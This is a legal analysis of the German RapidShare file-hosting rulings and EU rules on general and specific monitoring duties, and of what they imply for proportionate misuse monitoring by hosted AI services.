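# Proportionality of monitoring duties for hosted AI services: what the RapidShare rulings support

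## RapidShare, hosted AI services and the idea of a monitoring duty

RapidShare was a Swiss file host, open from 2002 to 2015, where anyone could store a file and share it through a link. Some users shared films, music and games without permission, and over several years German courts had to decide how closely RapidShare should monitor its users. Companies that offer AI models over the internet now face a similar question about how much the law may require the operator of a shared service to monitor all its users if most of them use it lawfully.

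In December 2010 the appeal court in Düsseldorf sided with RapidShare, holding that general suspicion of such services and their users was unjustified. Germany's Federal Court of Justice later set that judgment aside, as husovec.eu's *BGH on Liability of Rapidshare* records, so it has no legal force today, but its arguments remain relevant. Anyone who wants to impose a monitoring duty on an AI service, meaning a legal obligation to look for unlawful or dangerous use, still has to say how common misuse is, how well filters work, how they burden lawful users, what triggers the duty and whose content is at stake.

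### RapidShare around 2010

Users could upload any file to rapidshare.com and receive a download link. Anyone with the link could fetch the file through a browser. RapidShare offered no list of the files on its servers and no way to search them. This description comes from *Urheberrechtsverletzung im Internet* (2013), a later ruling by the Federal Court of Justice (Bundesgerichtshof) about copies of the film *The Reader*.

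Lauinger, Onarlioglu and colleagues (2013) explain in *Holiday Pictures or Blockbuster Movies?* that a file on a host of this kind stays private until the uploader shares the link. People who wanted an audience posted their links on blogs, forums and specialised search sites run by others. Making a pirated film public therefore involved both a file on RapidShare's servers and a link on another site. Film companies could find violations by reading the link sites, without access to the servers.

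An unshared file was less private than it sounds. In *On the privacy of file sharing services*, Nikiforakis, Gadaleta and colleagues (2010) describe the protection as security through obscurity, in which each file sat behind a secret address that "supposedly cannot be guessed". Nikiforakis later took part in an experiment that guessed such addresses on several unnamed hosts and, according to Lauinger and colleagues, found 310,735 files in 30 days.

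People could use RapidShare for free without registering, but a file uploaded this way could be downloaded by others no more than ten times. Mahanti, Williamson and colleagues recorded a year of traffic on the network of a university with 33,000 students and staff. Their paper, *Characterizing the File Hosting Ecosystem*, lists RapidShare's limits for free users in 2009: files of at most 200 megabytes, one download every 15 minutes, a wait before each download, and deletion of any file that nobody had downloaded for 60 days. Paying customers on the network downloaded about thirty times faster than free users. Over the year, people on the network downloaded 45,950 files from RapidShare and uploaded 253.

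RapidShare did not charge for storage. It earned money from premium accounts, which people bought mainly to download faster. Until July 2010, it also gave uploaders points towards a premium account based on how often others downloaded their files. Its income therefore depended on downloads, regardless of what the files contained.

RapidShare had few staff for its size. Swissinfo's *A tangled web of file sharing* reports the company's own figures from the late 2000s, when it had 40 million users a day and about 30 employees to look after 60 million files and 4.5 petabytes of data, or about two million files per employee. The service was still growing, and Mahanti and colleagues cite an estimate that its US users increased by 61% between May 2009 and May 2010.

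RapidShare publicly promised not to "spy out" what its customers uploaded. But the files were on its own machines, and an official of Switzerland's intellectual property institute told Swissinfo that the company could scan them for infringing material. The one technical limit was that RapidShare could not read an archive that an uploader had locked with a password, although it could still store and deliver it.

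### What a hosted AI service is

A hosted AI service is an AI model that runs on a provider's servers and is used through an app or a programming interface. The user sends a prompt, such as a question, a document or a picture. The provider's computers check that the account has permission, run the model on the prompt and send back the output. *Monitoring Misuse for Accountable 'Artificial Intelligence as a Service'* (Javadi, Cloete and colleagues, 2020) described this sequence when the typical product was face detection or translation. Chatbots follow the same sequence.

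They also list what a provider could use to look for misuse: data about the request (time, network address, size), the request itself, the response, and whatever the system produces along the way, such as the numerical encoding of a face. The provider collects some of this anyway. Amazon, Microsoft and Google all charged by use, which requires measuring it.

Hosted AI services differ from RapidShare in two technical ways. First, a file host can deliver a file without reading it, but a model ordinarily cannot answer a prompt that the provider's system cannot read, so the locked archive has no everyday equivalent. Second, a conversation with a model leaves no public link, so unless the user shows the output to someone, the provider is the only other party that could notice misuse.

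How much the provider can see depends on how people reach the model.

- In a chat app, the provider runs both the model and the app. It has the whole conversation and usually an account to go with it.
- Through a programming interface, another company's software sends the requests. The provider has each request and response but often does not know who the end user is or what happens to the output. Javadi and colleagues give the example of an object recognition service that one customer uses in a warehouse and another uses for video surveillance. Each image may look innocent. They suggest watching for patterns instead, such as an unusually high rate of face requests, and stress that a pattern of this sort only indicates possible misuse.
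- Some developers publish a model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that make the model work. Anyone can download these and run the model on their own computer. No prompt then reaches the developer, who has nothing to monitor.

A monitoring duty can therefore bind a company that runs a chat app or a programming interface, including one that serves paying customers with model weights published by someone else. Imposing the duty on the developer of those weights would not be useful after their release. This affects proportionality, because a strict duty on hosted services may push some of the people it is aimed at towards models that nobody monitors.

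Hosted AI services now operate on a scale comparable to RapidShare's, and their legal classification is unsettled. On 31 August 2026 the European Union designated ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, as a very large online search engine under the Digital Services Act, its main law on online intermediaries. The threshold is 45 million average monthly users in the EU (European Commission, *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) reports 159.1 million for ChatGPT's search function alone. But much of what people do with ChatGPT involves no web search. The Commission calls it a "hybrid service", and whether the chat function will be designated separately is still open.

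### The legal terms

To illustrate the terms, suppose a user uploads a copy of the film *The Reader* to RapidShare without permission and posts the link.

A hosting service stores information that its users supply, at their request. The Bundesgerichtshof classed RapidShare as a hosting service because the data on its servers was other people's information.

Under a liability exemption often called a safe harbour, a host is not liable for users' content that it does not know to be illegal. RapidShare therefore owes the film's distributor no damages for a copy it does not know about. Once it does know, it has to act quickly or lose the protection. The rule stood in Article 14(1) of the EU's E-Commerce Directive of 2000 and in the German statute implementing it. *Federal Supreme Court Clarifies Monitoring Obligations of Rapidshare File-Hosting Service* (Lewke, 2013) cites both. Because the exemption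 depends on ignorance, monitoring can be risky for a host. Javadi and colleagues raise this problem for AI providers, who may hesitate to monitor because doing so could increase their exposure to liability.

A German host that was not liable for damages could still face court orders. Under interferer liability (*Störerhaftung*), someone who contributes to another person's violation, without being a perpetrator or accomplice, can be ordered to stop if they breached a reasonable duty to check. If the distributor reports the film, and RapidShare deletes that copy but does nothing about the next one, a court can order it to prevent further copies. The outcome depends on how much checking is reasonable, and a research paper for the Bundestag, the German parliament, treats the extent of this duty as the main point of dispute.

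European law bars states from imposing general monitoring on hosts but permits specific monitoring. General monitoring means looking through everything that all users send or store, without a specific reason, as RapidShare would if it opened every upload to check for illegal content. Specific monitoring means looking for a defined item or violation that someone has reported or a court has identified, such as more copies of *The Reader* after the distributor's letter to RapidShare.

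### Proportionality in three steps

Proportionality requires a measure to be suitable, necessary and not excessive for its aim. Lawyers consider these three requirements in order, and a measure that fails any one of them is disproportionate. For example, a court could apply this test when deciding whether to make RapidShare use a keyword filter that flags any file whose name contains the title of a particular film.

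The measure is suitable if it helps at all to achieve the aim, so a filter that every uploader evades would be unsuitable. The filter will miss files that uploaders rename, but it will catch those they don't bother to rename. The Bundesgerichtshof took the view in 2013 that a keyword filter can be suitable even if it misses some violations.

A measure is necessary if no milder one would work equally well. Opening and viewing every file is more intrusive than filtering by file name, so if both would stop the same copies, only the filter passes this test. A host cannot show that the filter is unnecessary by pointing to a milder but less effective measure, such as a ban on piracy in its terms of use.

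The third and last step is to decide whether a suitable and necessary measure still does too much harm for what it achieves. The filter may delete a lawful buyer's backup of the film or a student's essay about it, and someone has to check the flagged files by hand. Whether those losses are acceptable depends on how much piracy the filter prevents and how serious that piracy is. There is no formula for this judgment, and most real disagreement is about it.

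The German courts did not set out their reasoning in quite this form. In the 2013 ruling, the judges asked what checks they could reasonably expect of the host, technically and economically, which combines the steps in one question. The Düsseldorf court reportedly called the measures proposed to it "unreasonable or pointless", and those words express two fairly distinct objections. A pointless measure is unsuitable, while an unreasonable one may work but places too great a burden on the host.

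### Look, block, keep records, report

A "monitoring" duty can require an operator to look at what users do, block some of it, keep records, report users to someone outside, or do several of these at once. These obligations burden different people.

An early decision against RapidShare combined two of these. EDRi, an association of digital rights groups, reported in *RapidShare needs to check every file for copyright infringement* that in 2008 a Hamburg court required the company to check every file and log alleged infringers' IP addresses (the network addresses of their connections). Checking files affects every user slightly, while a log affects fewer people but lasts, and somebody can demand it later. In April 2009 RapidShare gave major record labels the personal details of users who had uploaded copyrighted music, which was far more serious for those users than having a file deleted.

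For an AI service, looking for prohibited content usually means running a classifier, a model that scores how likely a prompt or output is to belong to a prohibited category. Blocking means refusing the prompt, withholding the output or closing the account. Keeping records means storing conversations and flags, and reporting might mean notifying the police. A user who is wrongly blocked loses an answer and can rephrase the question, but a user who is wrongly reported may have to explain a private conversation to an investigator. The same error rate can therefore be tolerable for one obligation and excessive for another, so each obligation needs to be assessed separately under the three steps.

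The four do not always occur together, either. Javadi and colleagues note that Microsoft limited how fast customers could send requests to its face service, and that Amazon would not detect more than 100 faces in a single image. Both limits hinder mass surveillance without anyone examining what a particular customer is doing. Where such a limit works as well as reading everyone's requests, a duty to read them fails the necessity step.

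### An argument by analogy

The RapidShare cases concerned copyright in stored files, and no judge in them considered an AI service. Applying their reasoning to AI is therefore an argument by analogy, and its strength depends on how similar the facts are. Some similarities are obvious, since both kinds of service run on central servers, have an enormous number of users and can be used for lawful or unlawful purposes, and neither kind of operator necessarily shares a wrongdoer's purpose.

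Other facts of the RapidShare cases fit hosted AI services less well. *Court Clears Rapidshare of Copyright Infringements* (Bron, 2010) reports that in a different case, in April 2010, the Düsseldorf court cleared the company partly because it provided storage and a link and published nothing itself. An AI provider's own model writes the output. The harm may also differ. A pirated film costs its owner money, while some misuse screening is meant to stop people getting help with weapons or attacks on computer systems, and the third step of the test allows heavier burdens for more serious aims. Finally, the distributor of *The Reader* could name the film, find the links and send a letter, but the future victim of something planned in a private chat usually doesn't know there is anything to report.

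## What the Düsseldorf court decided and what the Federal Court of Justice changed

Atari Europe, the company behind the computer game *Alone in the Dark*, sued RapidShare after users uploaded copies of the game to its servers. TorrentFreak's *Supreme Court* dates the start of the dispute to 2008. RapidShare deleted the copies that Atari reported, so the parties were arguing about copies that nobody had reported yet. Atari wanted RapidShare to filter its users' files and take further steps to keep the game off the service.

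According to EDRi's *RapidShare wins another alleged copyright infringement case* (2011), the regional court in Düsseldorf found in March 2010 that RapidShare had done too little. The Düsseldorf appeal court reversed that decision in December 2010, but allowed a further appeal because the Federal Court of Justice (Bundesgerichtshof) had not yet decided what a file host must do to avoid interferer liability. On 12 July 2012 the Federal Court of Justice set the appeal judgment aside and sent the case back to Düsseldorf.

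### Where the two quotations come from

English accounts of the December 2010 judgment rely on two phrases, one of which is "general suspicion". The judges wrote of a "Generalverdacht gegen Sharehoster-Dienste und ihre Nutzer, der so nicht zu rechtfertigen ist", a general suspicion of file-hosting services and their users that cannot be justified in this way. *Generalverdacht* is an everyday German word for suspecting a whole group because of what some of its members do. The usual English version omits *so* ("in this way").

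The judges objected to the factual assumption that people used RapidShare mostly for piracy. They did not rule that an operator may look for violations only by users it already suspects. Quoting the phrase against a monitoring duty for AI services therefore stretches it beyond what the judges meant, unless the case for that duty assumes that most users misuse the service.

The other phrase, "unreasonable or pointless", reached the English-language press through a RapidShare statement. Cork (2011), in *Atari Loses Copyright Claim Against RapidShare*, quotes the company as saying that the court "deemed the additional measures required by Atari to be unreasonable or pointless". This is a fair enough summary, since Bron describes the same two objections in an earlier ruling by the same court, which found some measures too much to expect of RapidShare and others technically unsuitable. But RapidShare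 won the case and the summary is its own, so the exact wording should not be given much weight.

On 27 April 2010, in a case brought by the film distributor Capelight Pictures, the Düsseldorf court made its best-known claim about RapidShare's users: one can assume that the vast majority use the storage service lawfully, and those who misuse it are an "absolute minority". The claim has since been attributed to the Atari case, but the press was quoting it in early May 2010, seven months before the Atari judgment. Music Week also attributes the point about lawful users to an earlier Düsseldorf ruling.

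The court's statement is weak evidence. The German sentence opens with "Es ist davon auszugehen" ("one can assume") and refers to no figure, sample of files or survey of users. RapidShare could not easily have supplied a figure, because it had promised not to look at its customers' files. In effect, the court gave users the benefit of the doubt and left it to rights holders to show that misuse was common.

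### Why each measure failed in Düsseldorf

Before it heard Atari's case, the Düsseldorf court had ruled against Capelight twice, in April and July 2010. Those rulings contain much of the reasoning for which the Atari judgment later became known, so this section discusses all three together, measure by measure.

Most of the argument was about keyword filters. Digital Media Wire reports that in 2009 a lower court ordered RapidShare to filter words such as "insomnia" and "skinhead", after copies of the films *Insomnia* and *Inside a Skinhead* appeared on the service. The appeal court rejected that filter in April 2010 because it would probably flag legitimate files. RapidShare (2010) made the same point in a press release, citing *Insomnia* and *The Fall* as titles that are also ordinary words. A filter for "insomnia" would flag a sleep researcher's data as well as the film. The appeal court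 also saw no compelling sign of illegal content in a file name, because uploaders could call a file whatever they liked.

In July the court also ruled out a filter for full film titles, even though it would make such mix-ups rarer. Its reason this time was that German copyright law allows people to copy films and music for their own use and to share them with a limited number of people close to them. A file named with a film's full title may therefore contain that film and still be lawful.

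More precise matching would answer the objection about the sleep researcher but not the one about private copies, because a private copy can be identical to a pirate's file in name and content. A filter that checks only the file cannot detect the difference, which lies in what the owner does with the link afterwards.

Atari wanted RapidShare to go further by searching for files containing certain keywords and automatically deleting every match. The court refused, EDRi reports, because this would also delete lawful files that contained the same words. EDRi's *Germany* mentions a cruder proposal from the Capelight litigation to block files in the .rar format, which is commonly used to pack large files into one archive. Pirates used the format, but many people also used it to send lawful files, and the court objected that the block would catch far too many of these.

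The court rejected manual review mainly because it would take too much work. RapidShare had few staff for its millions of files, and in the July ruling the court added that having staff open files would harm users' privacy. Atari also asked for a manual check of suspicious files only. TorrentFreak's *RapidShare’s Measures Against Piracy Are Sufficient, Court Rules* lists this among the measures the court turned down, and GamesIndustry.biz's *Atari loses out in Rapidshare lawsuit* gives the reason as too much work. That refusal is harder to defend than refusing a general check, because the work depends on how many files look suspicious, and the name of one computer game should not produce an unmanageable number.

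One measure considered in the April 2010 case was to block IP addresses from which somebody had already uploaded a pirated file. Bron reports that the court found this unsuitable because so many different people used the same addresses that the chance of catching another violation was disproportionately small. A university network or a café can put hundreds of people behind one address, and many home connections regularly receive a new one, so blocking by address would mostly affect people who had done nothing wrong.

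Finally, Atari wanted RapidShare to get links removed from other companies' search sites. RapidShare did not run those sites, and deleting a file already makes every link to it useless. The court considered this demand impossible, unreasonable or pointless too. In the July case, it had declined to make RapidShare pursue the people who spread the links.

In April 2010 the Düsseldorf court accepted that once a rights holder has informed a host of a clear violation, the host must block the file and take reasonable precautions against similar violations. But it found no precaution, beyond those RapidShare already took, that would work at a bearable cost. Its disagreement with other courts was therefore mostly about what filters and staff could achieve.

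### The opposite view in Hamburg

Hamburg's appeal court, which ranks equally with Düsseldorf's, had been ruling against RapidShare for years. In 2008 it required the company to check every file, and on 30 September 2009 it again found the company liable for its users' violations. In February 2010 a court in Hamburg ordered RapidShare to block pirated books from six publishers and, as quoted in Los Angeles Times' *German court throws the book at RapidShare* (2010), to "take precautions going beyond this". Courts in the two cities thus disagreed about whether the same safeguards were enough, and Complete Music Update's *RapidShare wins appeal in Atari copyright case* called the German rulings "a little inconsistent".

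On 14 March 2012 the Hamburg appeal court moved some way towards the Düsseldorf court's position, dropping its earlier view on two points. It now accepted that RapidShare's business did not consist only of spreading illegal content and in principle deserved legal protection. It also accepted that uploading a protected file does not by itself make the file public, which happens only when someone spreads the link. A collection of official case summaries on FragDenStaat, a German public records platform, includes the judgment. Mondaq's *Rapidshare copyright infringement decision* notes that the judges referred to the growing popularity of cloud computing, and that both RapidShare and its opponent, the music rights society GEMA, considered the verdict a success.

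RapidShare's duties remained heavy, which favoured GEMA. RapidShare had to watch sites that collected links to its files, remove links it recognised as illegal, look for similar ones, and observe the market in general. The Hamburg judges did not regard it as a neutral intermediary. They held that by letting people use the service anonymously, it actively helped violations from which it profited indirectly. RapidShare replied that a German statute obliged online services to allow anonymous use. The statute applies only where anonymity is technically possible and reasonable, and according to the European Audiovisual Observatory, the court answered that this was clearly not the case here, given "the dangers posed by the defendant's business model".

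Once a court accepts that the upload itself is not yet a violation, it also has to accept that an upload filter acts before anyone has broken the law, and in many cases against people who never will. The Federal Court of Justice had to deal with this problem too.

### The Federal Court of Justice in July 2012

In the Atari case (I ZR 18/11), the Bundesgerichtshof shared several of the Düsseldorf court's starting points. It did not regard RapidShare as the wrongdoer, as husovec.eu notes from the court's press release. The Bundesgerichtshof restated the other shared points in its later judgment on the film *The Reader*. It had found that the service was not designed for piracy and had many common lawful uses, such as storing private or business data and exchanging one's own pictures and films with friends. It had also accepted that fast transfers, long storage and large file sizes matter to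 many lawful users, and that nobody could expect RapidShare to examine everything people uploaded.

The Federal Court of Justice disagreed with the Düsseldorf court about what a host must do after a notice. Once Atari had told RapidShare about a clear violation involving a particular game, RapidShare had to block the reported file at once and do whatever was technically and economically reasonable to stop others from offering the game through its servers. This could include a keyword filter for the game's title. The court also considered it reasonable for RapidShare's staff to check a small, single-digit number of link sites by hand. EDRi's *German Federal Supreme Court rules in the RapidShare case* likewise reports that RapidShare had no general duty to monitor uploads but might have to take further measures after a notice.

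The Bundesgerichtshof sent the case back so that the Düsseldorf court could apply the correct standard, and did not itself order a filter. The full reasons took time to appear, and Horten (2012) still did not have them when writing *File-hosting liability* at the end of September.

The Federal Court of Justice did not find in its 2012 ruling, on the facts established in Düsseldorf, that RapidShare had itself encouraged piracy. In that respect the ruling was more favorable to the company than the next one. As a court of final appeal, the Federal Court of Justice reviews the law and largely takes the facts from the court below, so its next RapidShare ruling relied largely on facts established in Hamburg.

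### *The Reader*: notice on Friday, copies on Monday

On Friday 27 November 2009, the German distributor of *The Reader* (*Der Vorleser*) wrote to RapidShare that the film was publicly available through its service without permission. RapidShare deleted the files named in the letter. On Monday 30 November, people could still download the film from fourteen other storage locations on RapidShare's servers, whose addresses all contained "orleser" and "DVD".

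A Hamburg court ordered RapidShare to stop this. In March 2012 the appeal court upheld the order but narrowed it to a ban on letting others make the film public. The Federal Court of Justice dismissed RapidShare's further appeal on 15 August 2013 (I ZR 85/12). Its reasons are the fullest statement of what German law required of a file host at the time.

The Federal Court of Justice approved the Hamburg court's view that it could impose "keine anlasslose, wohl aber eine anlassbezogene Überwachungspflicht" (no duty to monitor without cause, but a duty to monitor in response to a cause). The cause is a notice of a clear violation involving a specific work. RapidShare had no duty to look for *The Reader* before 27 November 2009. From that day it had to look for the work, both to end the reported violation and to prevent new ones.

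The scope of the duty depends on what counts as a repeat of the same violation. The judges defined a repeat by the work infringed. Any copy of *The Reader*, from any user and in any file, was a violation of the same kind because it infringed the same copyright. RapidShare would have had an easy task if only the same file, or further uploads by the same person, had counted.

A parallel judgment of the same day, I ZR 80/12, concerned more than 4,800 music titles. According to the summary that FragDenStaat hosts, the duties apply to each work for which the host has received notice of a clear violation, and a long list of works does not reduce them. On proportionality, this is the least convincing part of the case law. One title is easy to search for, but a search for several thousand will catch many more lawful files, particularly because song titles tend to be ordinary. The headnote sets no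 point at which the combined burden becomes excessive.

A keyword filter also has to read the name of every new upload to find a match, so a duty that arises only after a notice can still involve an automatic check of all users. The notice limits what the host must search for, but it does not limit the search to people who have given some reason for suspicion. That was a real loss for those who had objected in 2010 to treating all users as suspects.

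### Why RapidShare's own measures were not enough

RapidShare told the court that a team of seventeen dealt with misuse around the clock, following up reports and checking relevant websites to find violations themselves. The Federal Court of Justice found this insufficient because staff numbers and working hours did not show how thorough the checks were, and RapidShare had not described any concrete step to keep *The Reader* from reappearing on its service. The Hamburg court had similarly objected that it could not tell when or how the checks took place, who did them, or what resulted.

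The company also used hash matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known prohibited files. Its filter used MD5 fingerprints, which are always the same for identical files but change with almost any alteration. A pirate could therefore get past the filter by compressing a film again or packing it into a new archive. A copy of the same film from a different source would also get past it, even if the uploader wasn't trying to evade it. The judges concluded that such filters could prevent violations only to a small extent. Their conclusion concerned exact matching and leaves open how they would have regarded a technique that recognises altered copies.

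RapidShare also gave rights holders a tool to delete files directly. They could use it only for files or links they had already found, and they had no way to search the servers for others. Uploaders remained anonymous, so rights holders could not pursue them either. The judges distinguished this tool from a programme they had discussed in a 2010 trademark case about children's high chairs sold online. One reason was that a copyright violation of this sort is obvious as soon as someone publishes a link to the protected work. Giving the distributor a deletion tool did not relieve RapidShare of its own part of the work.

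RapidShare's terms of use forbade illegal uploads, a ban the courts considered necessary but not very effective. RapidShare said that it also had a keyword filter, but the fourteen surviving copies proved that it had not set the filter to show similar results. An exact search for *Der Vorleser* misses a file whose name contains only "orleser". The judges required RapidShare to search for the full title and obvious shortened forms, and to have a person check what the filter found.

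This manual check is the main answer to the Düsseldorf court's concern about ambiguous words. Atari had proposed automatic deletion, which would remove a file at every ambiguous match. If a member of staff looks first, the sleep researcher's data survive, though the check takes working time and involves some intrusion. The Federal Court of Justice added that RapidShare could ask its users for consent to look inside their files in suspicious cases, as far as necessary to rule out a violation. It saw no obstacle in a 2011 EU Court of Justice ruling against a filtering order, partly because that ruling concerned an internet access provider.

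RapidShare also had to search for links outside its own service. In 2012 it had seemed reasonable to check a single-digit number of link sites, but the judges later explained that this number reflected Atari's claim and the facts found in Düsseldorf and was never a general limit. In *The Reader* they approved a comprehensive and regular check of link sites that pointed to RapidShare. The company had to look for the title and read the accompanying descriptions, run suitable queries on general services such as Google, Facebook and Twitter, and if necessary use web crawlers, programs that visit pages automatically. The judges reasoned that if people looking for a free film could find these links, a company that knew the business could too.

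The Düsseldorf court had rejected a duty to remove links from sites that RapidShare did not control. The Federal Court of Justice required RapidShare to use those sites to get information about the files it hosted. This is more practical, and it is less intrusive than searching private storage because a person who posts a link on a public site has chosen to make the file public.

The order only forbade RapidShare to let others make the film publicly available. The judges did not list the precise steps this required, so the company had to work them out from the reasons given in the judgment. The judges admitted that this would push part of the dispute into the enforcement stage, where a court decides whether to impose penalties. They thought this unavoidable because nobody can foresee exactly how the next violation will happen, and they pointed out that a court can penalise only culpable breaches.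 An operator must still decide how much monitoring is enough while facing a possible fine, and the safest choice is usually to do more.

### Why the business model widened the duty

Under German case law, a host has more extensive duties if its service is especially prone to misuse, either because the business was designed for violations from the start or because the operator's own measures increase the danger. RapidShare's business was not designed for violations from the start, but in 2013 the Federal Court of Justice accepted the Hamburg court's finding that the company's own measures increased the danger.

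The reasoning started from RapidShare's reliance on premium accounts, which became more attractive the more someone downloaded. The Hamburg court believed that only highly attractive files are downloaded in very large numbers, and that such files are usually illegal. If so, RapidShare's revenue grew with piracy. The reward points it still gave out at the time of the distributor's notice supported the same conclusion, since a popular film earned an uploader more points than a family video.

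The weakest part of the reasoning is the claim that heavily downloaded files are usually illegal. The Federal Court of Justice itself mentioned an exception, software updates meant for large numbers of people. It reviewed only whether the Hamburg court's assessment contradicted logic or general experience, not whether the claim was true, and found no such contradiction. It cited no measurement for the claim, and the Düsseldorf court gave none for its statement about an "absolute minority".

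The two assumptions can both be true, because one is about people who use the storage service and the other is about downloads. Suppose that 95 of every 100 uploaders store files that nobody else downloads, while the other five upload pirated films that thousands of people download. Then nearly all uploaders act lawfully even though nearly all downloads are illegal. The Düsseldorf court was thinking of the lawful uploaders whom a filter might hurt, while the Hamburg court was thinking of the traffic from which RapidShare made its money.

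The other factor was that users could act anonymously. The judges held that this made the service more attractive for illegal use, even though a statute required online services to offer anonymity where they reasonably could. They did not order RapidShare to identify its users, but they counted anonymity towards a heavier duty to check, which puts operators who want to protect users' privacy in a difficult position.

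A host that increased the danger of infringement still had to act only after a notice about a specific work. Even then, it did not have to examine every file, because that would endanger a business with many lawful uses. The increased danger affected how much the host had to do after the notice. Because of it, RapidShare had to keep monitoring the web rather than check only a handful of link sites.

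RapidShare also avoided liability as an accomplice to its users' violations, which is a more serious charge. An accomplice must know of a specific violation that is about to happen, and the Hamburg court had not found that RapidShare did. Knowing in general that some customers were pirates was not enough.

### Lawful copies as an acceptable loss

RapidShare objected that a title filter would delete lawful backups, an argument that had succeeded before the Düsseldorf court in July 2010. The Federal Court of Justice accepted that this could happen in individual cases but found it tolerable.

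The court also accepted that an upload alone does not show that the uploader plans to publish the file. But it held that once somebody has unlawfully distributed a particular film through a service, each new upload of that film creates a risk of further unlawful distribution. Given how much danger RapidShare's business model created, the company had to counter that risk effectively. RapidShare warned that there would be enough wrongful deletions to threaten its existence, but the judges replied that nothing in general experience supported this.

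That reply concerns the company's survival and barely addresses the person whose backup disappears. The judgment contains no estimate of how many such people there might be. Still, the loss is limited. It affects only people who store a work that someone has already pirated through the same service, anyone with the original disc can make another copy, and nobody reports these users to the police. Accepting this loss to stop film piracy does not mean approving every burden that a filter can place on a lawful user.

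### What remained of the Düsseldorf reasoning

The table compares the Düsseldorf court's propositions from 2010 with the two Bundesgerichtshof rulings on *Alone in the Dark* and *The Reader*.

| Düsseldorf, 2010 | Bundesgerichtshof, 2012 and 2013 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RapidShare has many ordinary lawful uses. | It agreed, and did not consider the service designed for piracy. | Survived |
| Nobody can expect RapidShare to check every upload. | It agreed, even for a host that increases the danger of piracy. | Survived |
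| RapidShare is not an accomplice merely because some users are pirates. | It agreed, as long as the company does not know of a specific violation about to happen. | Survived |
| Those who misuse the service are a small minority, and to assume otherwise is general suspicion. | It confirmed the lawful uses but not the minority, and in 2013 accepted that mass downloads usually involve illegal files. | Narrowed |
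| Manual checks are too much work. | This holds for all uploads, but staff must check what a title filter finds. | Narrowed |
| RapidShare need not act against links on other sites. | It must search such sites for links to reported works. | Rejected |
| A keyword filter is unreasonable because it may hit lawful files. | After a notice the host must filter for the title, and the loss of some lawful backups is tolerable. | Rejected |
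| RapidShare's existing measures are sufficient. | Deleting reported files and matching exact copies is not enough. | Rejected |
| Checks by IP address are unsuitable. | The duties it approved in 2013 include no such checks. | Not taken up |

The law on host liability has developed since these rulings. In a dispute over YouTube, the Bundesgerichtshof (2018) referred questions about copyright and hosting to the EU Court of Justice, which answered them on 22 June 2021. The German court then gave judgment on 2 June 2022. RapidShare had already closed on 31 March 2015, after a move towards private paid storage caused it to lose most of its users and staff.

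## General and specific monitoring duties in law

In 2013, the Federal Court of Justice required RapidShare to look for *The Reader* but not to examine every file. This followed an EU rule that forbids general monitoring duties but allows specific ones. Although the rule's wording has barely changed since 2000, its meaning has changed a good deal because the EU Court of Justice, which has final authority to interpret it, has not always distinguished general from specific duties in the same way.

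### The rule in its two versions

Article 15 of the European Parliament and Council's *Directive 2000/31/EC* (2000), known as the E-Commerce Directive, forbade member states to impose on providers a general obligation "to monitor the information which they transmit or store" or "actively to seek facts or circumstances indicating illegal activity". The ban protected services that merely transmit information, services that keep temporary copies to speed up transmission, and hosts.

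The directive allows narrower duties in its recitals, the numbered explanations at the start of an EU law that courts use to interpret it. Recital 47 limits the ban to general obligations and exempts "monitoring obligations in a specific case". Recital 48 lets member states require hosts to take reasonable care to detect and prevent certain types of illegal activity. The directive defines neither "general" nor "specific". A generous reading of recital 48 could justify almost any reasonable filter, while recital 47 seems to allow little beyond individual orders.

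The rule has been in Article 8 of the Digital Services Act since 17 February 2024, with both halves in one sentence (Council of the European Union, 2022). Article 15 was addressed to member states, but Article 8 is not addressed to anyone in particular, so its wording is not limited to national law. Recital 30 again permits monitoring in a specific case, and it extends the ban to obligations that exist only "de facto". A law could therefore violate Article 8 without mentioning monitoring if providers can comply with it only by monitoring everyone.

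Under Article 7 of the same act, a host does not lose its liability exemption solely because it voluntarily looks for illegal content, in good faith and with care. It can still lose the exemption by failing to act on what it finds, since recital 22 counts a host's own investigations among the ways it can gain knowledge of illegal content.

A court does not weigh the benefits of a general monitoring duty, because the legislature has already banned such duties. A specific duty must still pass the proportionality test. In practice the two tests overlap, since the Court of Justice has used cost and burden to explain why a duty is too general. The ban protects only intermediary services, so an AI provider can rely on it only if the provider counts as one.

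### Filters against everything: eBay, Scarlet and Netlog

The cosmetics company L'Oréal sued eBay in London because sellers on its marketplace offered counterfeits, testers that were never meant for sale, and products intended for markets outside Europe. In July 2011 the Court of Justice held that national courts must be able to order a marketplace to help prevent further violations as well as end existing ones. But national courts could not make eBay actively monitor all the data of all its customers to prevent any future violation. That would conflict with Article 15 and with the requirement that measures protecting intellectual property be fair and not excessively costly. The Court said that a marketplace could, for example, be ordered to suspend a seller to prevent that person from infringing the same trade marks again.

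The *L'Oréal* judgment also limited who can use the liability exemption. A marketplace that helps sellers promote particular offers, or present them better, has an active role and cannot claim the exemption for those offers. *Platform Responsibility in the European Union* cites *L'Oréal* and one other case for the distinction between a neutral and an active role.

Four months later the Court decided *Scarlet Extended*. SABAM, a Belgian society that collects royalties for composers, had obtained an order requiring Scarlet, an internet access provider, to stop its customers from exchanging SABAM's music through file-sharing software. The Court held that EU law ruled out the necessary filter, which it described as examining all communications passing through Scarlet's network, applying to all customers indiscriminately, working preventively, running at Scarlet's sole expense, and having no time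 limit.

In February 2012, in *SABAM v Netlog*, the Court gave the same answer about a social network with tens of millions of users. Netlog was a host because it stored its users' profiles and files. The proposed filter would have required it to go through nearly everything its users stored, pick out files containing protected works, decide which of them users were sharing unlawfully, and block those. The judges considered this general monitoring and noted that the filter would also protect works created after Netlog installed it.

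The Court's second reason was based on the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. Copyright is a protected right but not an absolute one, and the filter failed to strike a fair balance between it and three other rights. The company would have had to run a complicated, costly and permanent system, which restricted its freedom to do business. The system would also have processed users' personal data. It might have blocked lawful communications too, because copyright exceptions differ between countries and some works are free for anyone to use. The Düsseldorf judges had made a similar point about private copies in July 2010.

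Neither judgment says which of the five features was decisive. A filter that lacked one or two of them might have been lawful, so lower courts could readily distinguish their own cases. In 2013 the Federal Court of Justice relied on the fact that Scarlet was an access provider, but that does not distinguish *Netlog*. A better distinction is that RapidShare had to look for a named film after receiving a letter about it, while SABAM wanted protection for its whole repertoire, present and future.

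### Copies of a single comment

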